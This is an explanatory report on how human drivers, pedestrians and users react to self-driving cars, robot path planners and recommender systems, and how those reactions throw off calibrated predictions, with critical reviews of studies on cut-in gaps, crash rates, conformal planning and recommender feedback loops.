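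Mohammad and colleagues point out that Soni's and Trende's groups described the cars' behaviour to participants, while experiments without such a description found no difference. This explains only part of the disagreement, because Soni's participants accepted smaller gaps even before they read either description. However, they knew which car was supposed to be self-driving, and most had a background in science or technology.

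Describing automated cars to drivers was also not enough to change their behaviour in TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), a simulator trial by a British transport research company. TRL told 60 drivers that automated cars were risk-averse and obeyed the law, then asked them to cross a stream of traffic in which the gaps slowly grew. Of the drivers who entered a gap, 18% did so in front of an automated car when 20% of the cars were automated, and 82% did when 80% were automated. Drivers who ignored the type of car would have produced about the same shares. The size of the gap they accepted did not depend on the type of car either. Drivers did accept slightly smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated, 4.42 seconds on average compared with 4.62 (p = 0.04).

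In a second task, TRL's drivers could pull out to overtake in front of an approaching car. They did so in 21 of 120 drives when the car was clearly recognisable as automated, 15 of 120 when it was harder to recognise, and 9 of 120 when it had a human driver. Millard-Ball's argument predicts this order, but the numbers were too small for TRL to test the differences reliably.

Drivers also differ from one another. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, showed driving videos to 36 people and asked what they would do. Only the 12 whom a questionnaire classed as aggressive were significantly more likely to choose the aggressive option when the other car was automated than when a human drove it. The participants only stated their intentions, and the study was too small to show that the effect differed between aggressive and other drivers.

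The effect is clearest when drivers believe the car will yield and also have a reason to hurry. Drivers in Trende's experiment who had the belief but no time limit behaved much like TRL's drivers. On real roads, the number of people with both will vary by city and time of day, and may also grow as more people encounter the cars, so a developer can't correct the predictions once and assume the correction will last.

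### Cutting in on public roads

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looks for the effect in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings from Waymo's sensors. The sensors track every nearby vehicle, so the researchers could compare drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car with drivers who cut in front of human-driven vehicles in the same traffic. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles, and measured the distance between the bumpers as each car entered the lane.

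Drivers who cut in left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. If a developer fitted a model to the cut-ins in front of human drivers and used it to predict those in front of a Waymo car, the model would give the probabilities in the middle column below. The last column shows how often each gap occurred.

| Gap at the cut-in | In front of human drivers (predicted) | In front of the Waymo car (observed) |
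|---|---|---|
| Below 5 m | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| 5 to 10 m | 37.4% | 58.9% |
| 10 m or more | 48.2% | 32.0% |

The model is badly calibrated. For every 1,000 cut-ins, it predicts 518 gaps shorter than 10 metres, but the car would meet 680. It also predicts 144 gaps shorter than 5 metres, when only 91 would occur. An interval from 5 metres upwards would therefore have a stated coverage of 85.6% and an actual coverage of 90.9%, so a developer who checked only that interval would conclude that the model was cautious.

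Subtracting 2 metres from every predicted gap would roughly correct the median but make the prediction for very short gaps worse. The model would then give gaps below 5 metres a probability of at least 14.4%, and probably much more, because every human gap below 7 metres would be shifted below 5. The developer needs to refit the whole distribution, which doesn't take many records. With 706 cut-ins, the standard error of the 68% figure is less than two percentage points, and a company with cars already on the road can collect its own data. The problem is more serious for a first release and for traffic simulators, which, according to Alhuraish and colleagues, take their gap settings from studies of human drivers alone.

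### Why the gaps may differ

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps, and the calibration error is the same under both. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know will give way. Others may have come to feel, without thinking about it, that it is safe to pull in front of a car that brakes smoothly and reliably.

The gaps could also differ for reasons unrelated to how people regard the car. Cut-ins in front of the Waymo car were concentrated at highway speeds, while those in front of human drivers included more city traffic. The median speed of the car cutting in was 51.7 km/h in front of the Waymo car and 37.7 km/h in front of human drivers. Most of the difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gaps were then 7.51 metres for the Waymo car and 9.25 metres for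 human drivers.

This check leaves out the difference in speed between the two cars. The typical driver who cut in front of the Waymo car was going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for drivers who cut in front of human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues read this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to make room. But a short gap is safer when the car in front is faster, because the gap grows, so drivers might accept shorter gaps in front of any car they are passing by that much.

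The researchers acknowledge that the Waymo car also keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which gives other drivers more room to cut in. Two of the paper's figures are also inconsistent, which adds to the doubt. The smallest distance during the manoeuvre should never exceed the gap at entry, but its median for the Waymo car is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at entry. At least one of the two measures must differ from its description.

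The study compares how drivers behave around different vehicles without tracking changes over time, so it cannot show drivers learning to exploit self-driving cars. Waymo first released the dataset in March 2021, when few people outside Phoenix could have encountered one of its driverless cars. The shorter gaps may therefore mostly reflect drivers' reactions within a single encounter rather than adaptation over many.

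Even comparing following gaps between periods could mislead. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator among different numbers of automated trucks. When the trucks' share of new traffic rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. It fell because drivers always left more room behind trucks and now spent 48% of their following time behind one, up from 8%. They had not become more cautious, since they followed both trucks and other vehicles as closely as before. A developer who wants to detect adaptation has to compare gaps behind the same type of vehicle.

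Some evidence from real roads points the other way. In *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues used recordings from Waymo's cars to study drivers who followed or passed another vehicle on a highway. Drivers who passed a Waymo car left 0.78 metres more space to the side than those who passed a human driver. Compared with drivers following a human driver, those following a Waymo car kept a greater distance when it was travelling faster than 103 km/h, but a smaller distance when it was travelling slower than 42 km/h. Huang and colleagues suggest that drivers trust self-driving cars less at high speed and are curious about them at low speed.

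The passing result comes from only 63 events, 37 of them with a Waymo car, and the space between two cars depends on where both are in their lanes. Still, the larger margins don't contradict the shorter gaps in cut-ins, because a driver who follows or passes a Waymo car has to keep a safe distance herself, while one who cuts in relies on the Waymo car to do it. Soni and colleagues found a difference in the same situations, and none when participants were following. A developer who applied one correction for "drivers near a self-driving car" would therefore make some predictions worse.

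### Fewer crashes

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, found that Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. One might expect the opposite if drivers cut in more closely on Waymo's cars.

Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin,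 though the Austin figure is based on very few miles.

Whether a self-driving car is in a rear-end crash depends largely on other drivers. In 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes between a Waymo car and one other vehicle, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo car.

| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
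| Another vehicle ran into it from behind | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |

Waymo's software has the most control over the first kind of crash, and the improvement there is large. The second kind depends more on the driver behind, and the data don't rule out a lack of improvement. But the data contain no sign that people's behaviour around the cars made these crashes more common.

Cautious driving can make up for a wrong prediction. In the two seconds after another vehicle cut in, the Waymo car typically slowed by 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. A car that leaves enough room can brake when another driver does something its software did not predict, so the error makes the ride slower and less comfortable instead of causing a crash. A low crash rate, though good evidence of safety, is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are calibrated.

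The crash figures also don't cover freeways, where close cut-ins were most common. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during those years, so Teoh and colleagues excluded them for human drivers too. Even on the remaining roads, Waymo's cars may have driven in easier places. About 48% of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers also had to judge subjectively which incidents people would report, though they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

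Regulators would struggle to keep such a comparison up to date. Only Waymo publishes how many miles its cars travel without a driver, and the researchers had to sort through 1,692 federal reports by hand to find 977 separate incidents. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who considers the current system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

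### When the operator changes the car

An operator that finds other drivers cutting in more closely than predicted can make its cars more careful. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars add a buffer of at least 2 metres when a driver in the next lane might cut in. This would help if drivers kept behaving as they did in the recordings, but a car that leaves more room or brakes sooner also makes it easier to cut in.

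Suppose drivers cut in 25 centimetres closer for every extra metre of buffer. A 2-metre buffer then shortens the gaps by half a metre, so the operator adds another half metre, which shortens them again. The buffer settles at 2 / (1 − 0.25), or about 2.67 metres. If drivers came 75 centimetres closer for every metre, the operator would need 8 metres. If they came a full metre closer, no buffer would be large enough. The studies above did not measure this response. The same question applies to path planners with formal safety guarantees, since a guarantee may rest on how people behaved before the planner became more cautious.

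The operator can also make its cars more assertive, as Waymo has done. *It's Not Your Imagination* (SFist, 2025) reports that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been following the changes, showed them to a reporter during a ride. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported similar accounts that December. One driver saw two Waymo cars change lanes together in a tunnel, and police in San Bruno, California, stopped another Waymo car for an illegal U-turn.

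Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt other traffic, and that a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would. Waymo's stated concern was this disruption, so his account is not evidence that the company was responding to people who took advantage of its cars.

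The new style changes what other people can expect. In Millard-Ball's game, a pedestrian steps out because she is sure that the car will stop, so a car that seems less willing to stop should make her wait more often. The effect may not last, because the car must still stop for anyone who steps out, and people who discover this can go back to crossing in front of it. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether self-driving cars should vary their behaviour slightly to make them harder to exploit. This would be similar to the lender's coin toss between two cutoffs, but the operator of the cars has much less freedom. The operator could vary how early a car slows down for a driver who wants to cut in, but not whether the car stops for a pedestrian.

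People who have learned the cars' old driving style may also misjudge the new one. Marc Schreiber, one of the residents Bindley interviewed, was surprised when a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front on a crosswalk. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the software. Until other people learn the new style, some will expect the car to wait when it won't, and a model fitted to their behaviour during those months could be wrong again once they adjust.

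Any software update that changes how the cars drive can make earlier records less useful. Huang and colleagues could not find out whether Waymo had changed its software while their data was being collected, so they may have averaged responses to several driving styles. The cut-in dataset first appeared four years before the reports of assertive driving, and the IIHS crash data end in December 2024. An operator cannot learn from either dataset how closely people cut in on the cars Waymo runs today.

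## Planning a vehicle's path when others react to the plan

A self-driving car's planner has to leave a margin for errors in its predictions of where other people will go. If developers set that margin using old recordings and the car then drives differently, people may respond in ways that make the margin too small. Since 2025, several robotics research groups have proposed planners that measure the response and adjust to it.

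### One car and one pedestrian

Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian who is crossing the road. Its software predicts her walk and draws a circle around each predicted position, and the planner finds a path that stays clear of the circles. To set the circles' radius, the developer measures the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions during each of many past encounters. Split conformal prediction then uses these distances to choose a radius so that the circles should contain 90% of new pedestrians for their whole walk. Lars Lindemann and colleagues introduced planners of this kind in 2023, for surroundings that do not react to the plan.

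When pedestrians do react, the problem becomes circular, because the plan depends on the radius, the pedestrians' movements depend on the plan, and the radius needed depends on those movements. In an invented example, the car starts with a radius of 2 metres and keeps well away from everyone, so 90% of pedestrians stay within 0.8 metres of their predicted positions. The developer therefore reduces the radius to 0.8 metres. The car now passes closer and people step aside, so a radius of 1.4 metres is needed to contain 90% of them. In this example, each metre taken off the radius adds half a metre to the radius needed.

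The radius will settle at 1.2 metres if the developer keeps replacing it with the latest measurement. Until then, it is too small in every second round.

### Allowing for the next change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, present a method that keeps the radius large enough after each change:

1. Start with a radius wide enough to make the first plan safe.
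2. Carry out the plan n times and record how the pedestrians walk.
3. Find each pedestrian's largest prediction error, sort these errors, and take a value q slightly above the 90th percentile to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 runs, q is the 939th smallest.
4. Choose the smallest new radius that is at least q plus the farthest that the next change of plan could move a pedestrian.
5. Make a new plan with this radius, and repeat until the radius hardly changes.

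Step 4 is itself circular, because the next plan depends on the new radius. The method resolves this with two constants. The first is β: if no steering or speed command changes by more than some amount, the pedestrian's position changes by at most β times that amount. The second limits how much the commands change for each metre of change in the radius. Their product, κ, therefore limits how far the pedestrian can move for each metre of change in the radius.

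The new radius must be at least q + κ × (the change in radius). If the old radius r was too wide, the smallest new radius that meets this condition is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

If the old radius r was too small, the new radius should be (q − κr) / (1 − κ), provided κ is below 1. If κ is 1 or more, each extra metre of radius might require at least another metre, so no radius may be large enough, as with the buffer in the previous section.

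In the invented example, the true response is half a metre per metre. The table compares simple recalibration with the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues when a cautious developer sets κ to 0.8. Distances are in metres.

| Round | Radius, simple recalibration | Radius needed | Radius with allowance | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
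| 3 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, each new plan is safe in at least 90% of encounters. Under the old plan, at least 90% of pedestrians stay within q of their predicted positions. Switching to the new plan changes their positions by no more than the allowance, so they stay within the new radius.

The 95% applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the chances of a bad calibration could add up to 100%, so the safety of every plan isn't guaranteed. A developer could fix this by requiring 99.75% confidence in each round. With 1,000 runs, this would only move q from the 939th smallest error to the 955th.

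The researchers also prove that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to the final radius by at most 2κ / (1 − κ), which is one half when κ is 0.2. The radius can also converge at a higher κ, as it does in the example, where κ is 0.8. Without sampling error, a radius that starts too wide shrinks toward its final value without falling below it, for any κ below 1. The proof needs the stricter condition for a radius that has fallen below its final value, because the rule for widening it can overshoot.

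### Tests with a simulated pedestrian and quadcopters

In the first of two simulations, a car drives towards a goal while a pedestrian walks at 0.5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves away from the car, faster when the car is closer, but the predictor is designed not to account for this. The car must stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian. Each round has 1,000 runs of 50 steps.

The radius shrank and settled at about 0.78 metres when the researchers included the allowance for the next change of plan. The circles contained the pedestrian in about 90% or more of runs throughout, as intended. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, this share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stabilised. It also fell to nearly zero for two methods that kept their first calibration, which used a radius of about 0.54 metres.

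Coverage fell this far partly because the simulated pedestrians walked so similarly. Random variation in their walks had a standard deviation of only about 0.11 metres after 50 steps, so a radius that was 0.24 metres too small missed almost all of them. Real pedestrians vary more, so a radius with the same shortfall would probably still contain many of them.

The second simulation had one quadcopter flying among five others, with 200 runs in each round. The radius started at 8 metres. The first measurements gave a q of about 1.31 metres, and with κ at 0.6 the rule set the next radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1.02 metres. Coverage stayed above 90%, and a score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The radius converged even though κ was above 1/3, the limit for proven convergence.

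This experiment shows that the method can make a cautious planner more efficient, but it is a weak test of safety because no collisions occurred under any of the methods, including those that ignored reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among aircraft that all avoided collisions, so they reacted little to changes in the plan.

### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

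Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, start instead with no margin. They run the planner, measure the prediction errors, set a new margin, and repeat until the margin stops changing. Their guarantee applies to the final margin, while that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues covers every round.

Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges when the product of two sensitivity constants is below 1. The first limits how far the distribution of everyone's paths shifts per metre of change in the margin, and the second limits how much the calibrated margin changes per unit of that shift. Perdomo and colleagues proved an analogous condition for retraining.

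They argue that the second constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but it can be far larger under the distance they use, which averages over all paths. Suppose 90% of pedestrians stray 0.1 metres from their predicted positions and 10% stray 1 metre, so a radius of 0.1 metres has 90% coverage. If one more pedestrian in a thousand strays 1 metre, the average path shifts by less than a millimetre, but the radius needed for 90% coverage jumps from 0.1 metres to 1 metre, so the constant is 1,000. Convergence therefore depends on the errors having no such gap near the 90th percentile.

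In the simulations, two or three vehicles crossed a circle towards goals on roughly the opposite side. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided. The table shows the results with three vehicles, all of which used the same method.

| Method | Collisions | Positions outside the predicted region (target: 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction error | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
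| Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated four times | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained four times | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The paper's summary reports that success rates improved by "up to 9.6%" over other methods based on conformal prediction. This matches the relative increase in the three-vehicle simulation, where the success rate rose from 88.5% with a single calibration to 97.0%, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The improvement required retraining the predictor as well as recalibrating. Recalibration alone brought the errors close to their target, but the success rate was one percentage point lower than with a single calibration.

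With two vehicles, only one of which used conformal prediction, recalibration alone raised the success rate from 90.5% to 96.5%, and retraining raised it to 97.0%. The single calibration had been too cautious. Only 0.3% of positions fell outside the predicted region, although the target allowed 15%, and the vehicle sometimes got stuck. The same baseline was far too confident with three vehicles, so a developer can't correct for reactions by always widening or always narrowing the margin.

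In the two-vehicle simulation with recalibration alone, the collision rate over successive rounds was 42.5%, 0%, 6.5%, 2.5% and 0.5%. Collisions in the early rounds are acceptable in a simulator, but on a road the developer would need a method that already protects people in the first round.

### Limiting the size of each update

When Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating after their stopping rule was met, the margins in the three-vehicle simulation began to swing back and forth again. The rule checks only that the latest change was small, so it can be met even when the margins have not settled.

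To dampen such swings, they move the margin only part of the way towards each new measurement. Suppose each metre taken off the radius adds 1.5 metres to the radius needed. If the developer adopts each measurement in full, the distance from the stable radius grows by half every round. If the developer moves only halfway, the distance shrinks to a quarter every round. Smaller steps don't produce convergence when widening the radius by a metre makes the radius needed grow by more than a metre. They also leave an outdated margin in use for longer, so the next plan may be unsafe even when smaller steps make convergence more likely.

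Another approach, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), uses calibration data to find a policy that keeps risk within a limit. By the paper's account, earlier conformal methods adapt prediction sets to a fixed policy. The new method reweights the calibration data to correct for their influence on the choice of policy. It can also control risks other than missed coverage.

### Teams of robots and outside changes

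*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the step-by-step guarantee to teams with several types of robot. Each type has its own margin, and changing one type's margin can alter the errors of all the others. Robots on the same mission also affect one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore counts each mission as one data point per robot type, however many robots take part. If no new set of margins satisfies the safety condition, the team returns to its initial, cautious margins.

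In one simulation, six drones of two types carried a load together. The margins allowed for the difference between the force each drone intended to apply and the force it applied. They started at 1.5 newtons for both types and ended at 0.159 for the light drones and 1.481 for the heavy ones. Mission coverage was 99.93% and 96.11%, above the 90% target. This is the best-supported use of a sensitivity constant among these studies, because the researchers derived limits of 0.106 and 0.324 from the drones' equations, then compared missions that differed only in their margins and found that no response exceeded those limits.

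In a second simulation, teams of ground vehicles and drones moved in formation around obstacles. When the researchers did not allow for the effect of changing the margins, coverage fell below 90% and more robots hit obstacles. The sensitivity constants were 9.4 and 10.3, so each update could remove at most about a tenth of any excess margin. The robots in each team cooperate and the developer knows their equations, so predicting their movements is much easier than predicting those of strangers on a street.

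Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the vehicle. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the vehicle can observe a sign of the change, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce realistic prediction errors for the observed conditions, calibrate on these synthetic errors, and widen the resulting uncertainty estimates to allow for flaws in the generative model.

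They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten shifted versions of the obstacles' behaviour, five of which the generative model had never seen. With the extra widening, coverage stayed at the 90% target in all ten. A planner with a single old calibration often violated safety limits when it could not revise its path, and using synthetic errors without the widening did not prevent all of these violations. Letting the vehicle replan at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision rate is again weak evidence of calibration. The researchers leave reactions to the vehicle's own plan for future work. On a real road, obstacles' behaviour could shift while they also react to the car's plan, and none of these studies tests both together.

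### Accuracy on recordings and performance in control

Developers usually choose a predictor by comparing candidates' errors on recorded traffic, and calibrate it afterwards. In a recording, the other road users respond to the car that recorded them, whatever the new predictor forecasts. Once the predictor is deployed, its forecasts influence how the car drives, and other people respond to that driving in ways that the recording does not contain. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this mismatch the dynamics gap.

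One study compared ten motion predictors, from a rule that assumes constant speed to large neural networks, using two planners in a simulator where other road users react. Driving performance, measured by safety, comfort and speed, did not correlate strongly with a predictor's accuracy on recorded data, but it did correlate strongly with accuracy measured in the simulator while the predictor was helping to control the car. Computing time also mattered, since a slow predictor can leave the planner too little time to respond.

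The weak correlation has other causes besides reactions. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) also found in *Closing the Loop* that better accuracy on recordings did not always lead to better driving, although the other road users in their simulator replayed recorded movements and did not react. Driving also depended on how consistent the predictions were from one moment to the next and how well the predictor suited the planner. Standard tests don't measure this consistency because they use a single prediction per scene, while a car in traffic has to predict continuously.

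They also shrank three leading predictors:

| Predictor | Original parameters | Reduced parameters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionTransformer | 65.2 million | 9.3 million | 86% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 3.9 million | 74% |
| Autobot | 1.5 million | 0.74 million | 50% |

In some cases, models with up to 86% fewer parameters drove at least as well as the originals. Meanwhile, developers compete over tiny differences on recorded data. Bouzidi and colleagues note that only 8 centimetres separate the top 20 entries on Waymo's public leaderboard.

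Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose a score for evaluating predictors on recorded data. It combines accuracy with how well the predictor covers the different directions a neighbour might take, and weights the two according to how critical the situation is. In their tests, this score tracked driving performance better than the usual error measures.

The predictor with the smallest errors on recordings also gets the smallest safety margin there, measured by its conformal radius, but another predictor may need a smaller radius when it is controlling the car. A developer would do better to compare predictors by the radius each one needs under those conditions.

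### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues depends on a valid κ. If the developer in the invented example set κ to 0.2, the second radius would be 1 metre when 1.3 metres was needed. There is a hint that κ was also too low in the car-pedestrian simulation. The researchers also tested a slower version that searches for the new radius directly. If κ is a true upper limit, the search should not need a wider radius than the formula, but in the fourth round the search chose about 0.80 metres and the formula gave about 0.78. Noise could explain such a small difference.

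A limit derived from equations can be too loose to use. The paper's formula for β adds up the largest possible effects at every step, so β grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a β of about 190, assuming that the car always stays at least 0.8 metres away. Changing the car's speed by 5 centimetres per second would then require an allowance of more than 9 metres. Even very different plans could not make the pedestrian's position differ by more than 10 metres, because she never retreats faster than 1 metre per second and the walk lasts five seconds.

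Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be overly conservative and suggest estimating the constants by trying a range of radii. This is easy in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions under two plans. On a road, the developer would have to try narrow radii before knowing they were safe, and could observe each pedestrian's response to only one plan.

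There may also be no finite limit. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car seems to be slowing down and waits otherwise. A change of 1 centimetre per second in the car's speed could tip her decision and put her several metres from where she would have been, so β would have to be in the hundreds. The mathematics assumes that small changes in the plan have small effects, which is reasonable when a pedestrian just steps aside but fails when she is deciding whether to cross. The simulated pedestrian also only moves away from the car, whereas people in Millard-Ball's game of chicken step out because they expect a self-driving car to stop.

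The first plan must also be safe, but a radius wide enough to ensure this may rule out every path, and the guarantee applies only when the planner can find one. With a radius of 2 metres and a minimum separation of 0.8 metres, the car must stay at least 2.8 metres from each predicted position. The middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 1.75 metres from the kerb, so the car could not pass a pedestrian standing at the kerb without leaving its lane.

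Every result in these studies comes from simulation, where researchers can repeat one encounter as often as they like. Twenty rounds of 1,000 runs need 20,000 encounters that differ only by chance. On real streets, no two encounters have the same layout, traffic and starting positions. A developer would have to pool different situations, so the guarantee would hold only on average across them and might not hold at a particular crossing.

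These methods allow for people's reactions within an encounter but not for adaptation over months. The allowance depends on how much the plan changes, so it shrinks to zero as the plan settles, and the final radius includes no margin for later changes in behaviour. If prediction errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 11 centimetres, and people gradually came to stray 10 centimetres further, coverage would fall from 90% to about 65%.

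Regular recalibration would correct this after a delay. It would also test the assumptions, because κ limits how much the measured errors should rise after a given change in the radius. If the rise exceeds that limit by more than sampling error can explain, either κ is too low or something other than the latest change of plan has altered people's behaviour.

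## Recommender systems that learn from choices they shaped

The developer of a path planner can record how every pedestrian near the car walks, but a video service can record only how people respond to the videos it shows them. Its developers use those responses to train its recommender system, the software that picks videos for each user.

Learning from choices it shaped can make a recommender's uncertainty estimates wrong in two ways. First, selective feedback gives the system plenty of data on the items it promotes and almost none on the rest, even if users' tastes never change. Second, users can change their behaviour, either by acquiring new tastes from what they watch or by clicking differently to influence what they see next. Fybish and Susnjak list these as separate feedback loops, and they need different fixes. Showing neglected items more often fixes selective feedback, but if users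 respond to the recommender itself, data collected under the old one may not describe how they will respond to its replacement.

### Two series and an unlucky start

Suppose a service has one slot on its home page and two series that could fill it. Half of viewers finish an episode of series A, and 55% finish an episode of series B. The service doesn't know these rates, so it shows each series to 20 people. By luck, 12 of them finish A and only 8 finish B. From then on, the service always shows whichever series has the higher finishing rate so far. The table shows how the estimates change if exactly 50% of later viewers finish A.

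| Times A shown | Estimate for A | Standard error | Times B shown | Estimate for B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 11 points | 20 | 40% | 11 points |
| 100 | 52% | 5 points | 20 | 40% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | 1.6 points | 20 | 40% | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 0.5 points | 20 | 40% | 11 points |

The service will return to B only if A's finishing rate drops below 40%, which is unlikely, so B's estimate will probably stay 15 points too low. B's standard error is large enough that the 90% interval, from 22% to 58%, contains the true 55%, but the service's procedure does not use the standard error. A dashboard that averages the standard error over all recommendations would show about 0.5 points, because 99.8% of them were for A. A coverage check on new data would test only A's interval.

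Such bad luck is common. After 20 showings each, the worse series is ahead nearly a third of the time.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that systems which favour the current leader tend to underestimate every option. An option with a lucky start gets more showings, which bring its average back towards the truth. One with an unlucky start gets few, so its average stays too low. For example, if two series, A and B, each have a true completion rate of 50%, a service might show each one once and then give a third showing to the leader, or to A if they are tied. The expected average in the data is then 43.75% for each series.

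*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) calls the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners. The earlier paper's proof applies to an option and a time chosen in advance. If a developer stops collecting data when an option looks good, or reports whichever option is ahead, that option's average can be too high, like the 60% for A in the first row. So a developer can't correct the estimates by raising them all.

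### Simulated users with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the effects of selective feedback on a community of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item, guided by a good but imperfect idea of what they would enjoy and by the item's place in the recommended list.

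The researchers tested four ordinary recommenders. These ranked items by popularity, item attributes, the choices of a user's friends, or matrix factorization, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. For comparison, they simulated random recommendations and ideal ones based on users' true tastes. To measure how alike people's behaviour became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

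With a recommender trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted apart again. When retrained every round, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing without making users any happier with their choices. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. Matrix factorization and ranking by attributes made users about equally alike, but matrix factorization concentrated their choices on fewer items.

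*T-RECS* (2021), which presents a general simulation tool, repeated this study with 400 trials per recommender instead of ten. The results were qualitatively similar but not identical, and retraining again made the effect much larger. This confirmation is weaker than it appears because the original description was ambiguous on details such as whether new items stayed in users' lists. The replicators tried several versions and kept the one whose results came closest to the original.

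*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) gives more independent support. It criticises earlier simulations for relying on explicit ratings, testing too few kinds of recommender and leaving out periodic retraining. In its own simulations, the variety of items each person consumed shrank over time with every recommender and every dataset. The share of choices that people made through the recommender mainly affected how varied their consumption was initially, and had little effect on the decline. Comparing heavy and light users of recommendations at a single point in time could therefore miss the decline.

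### When exposure changes tastes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies users whose interests change. In its simulation, a user's interest in an item determines the probability p of a click. A click raises the interest by an amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ, so the average change per showing is δ × (2p − 1). If δ is positive, interest grows on average when p is above 50% and shrinks when p is below 50%, so an early lean toward or away from an item tends to get stronger.

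Each simulated user saw five out of 100 items at a time. Under every recommender except a random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks.

Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item moves to an extreme, but this doesn't follow from their equation. They drew δ uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowered interest, as when someone tires of a song. Interest in those items moves back towards a 50% chance of a click. Whether interest becomes extreme therefore depends on whether exposure raises or lowers it, which they assumed for each item in the simulation. They acknowledge that real interests are hidden, which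 makes this hard to measure.

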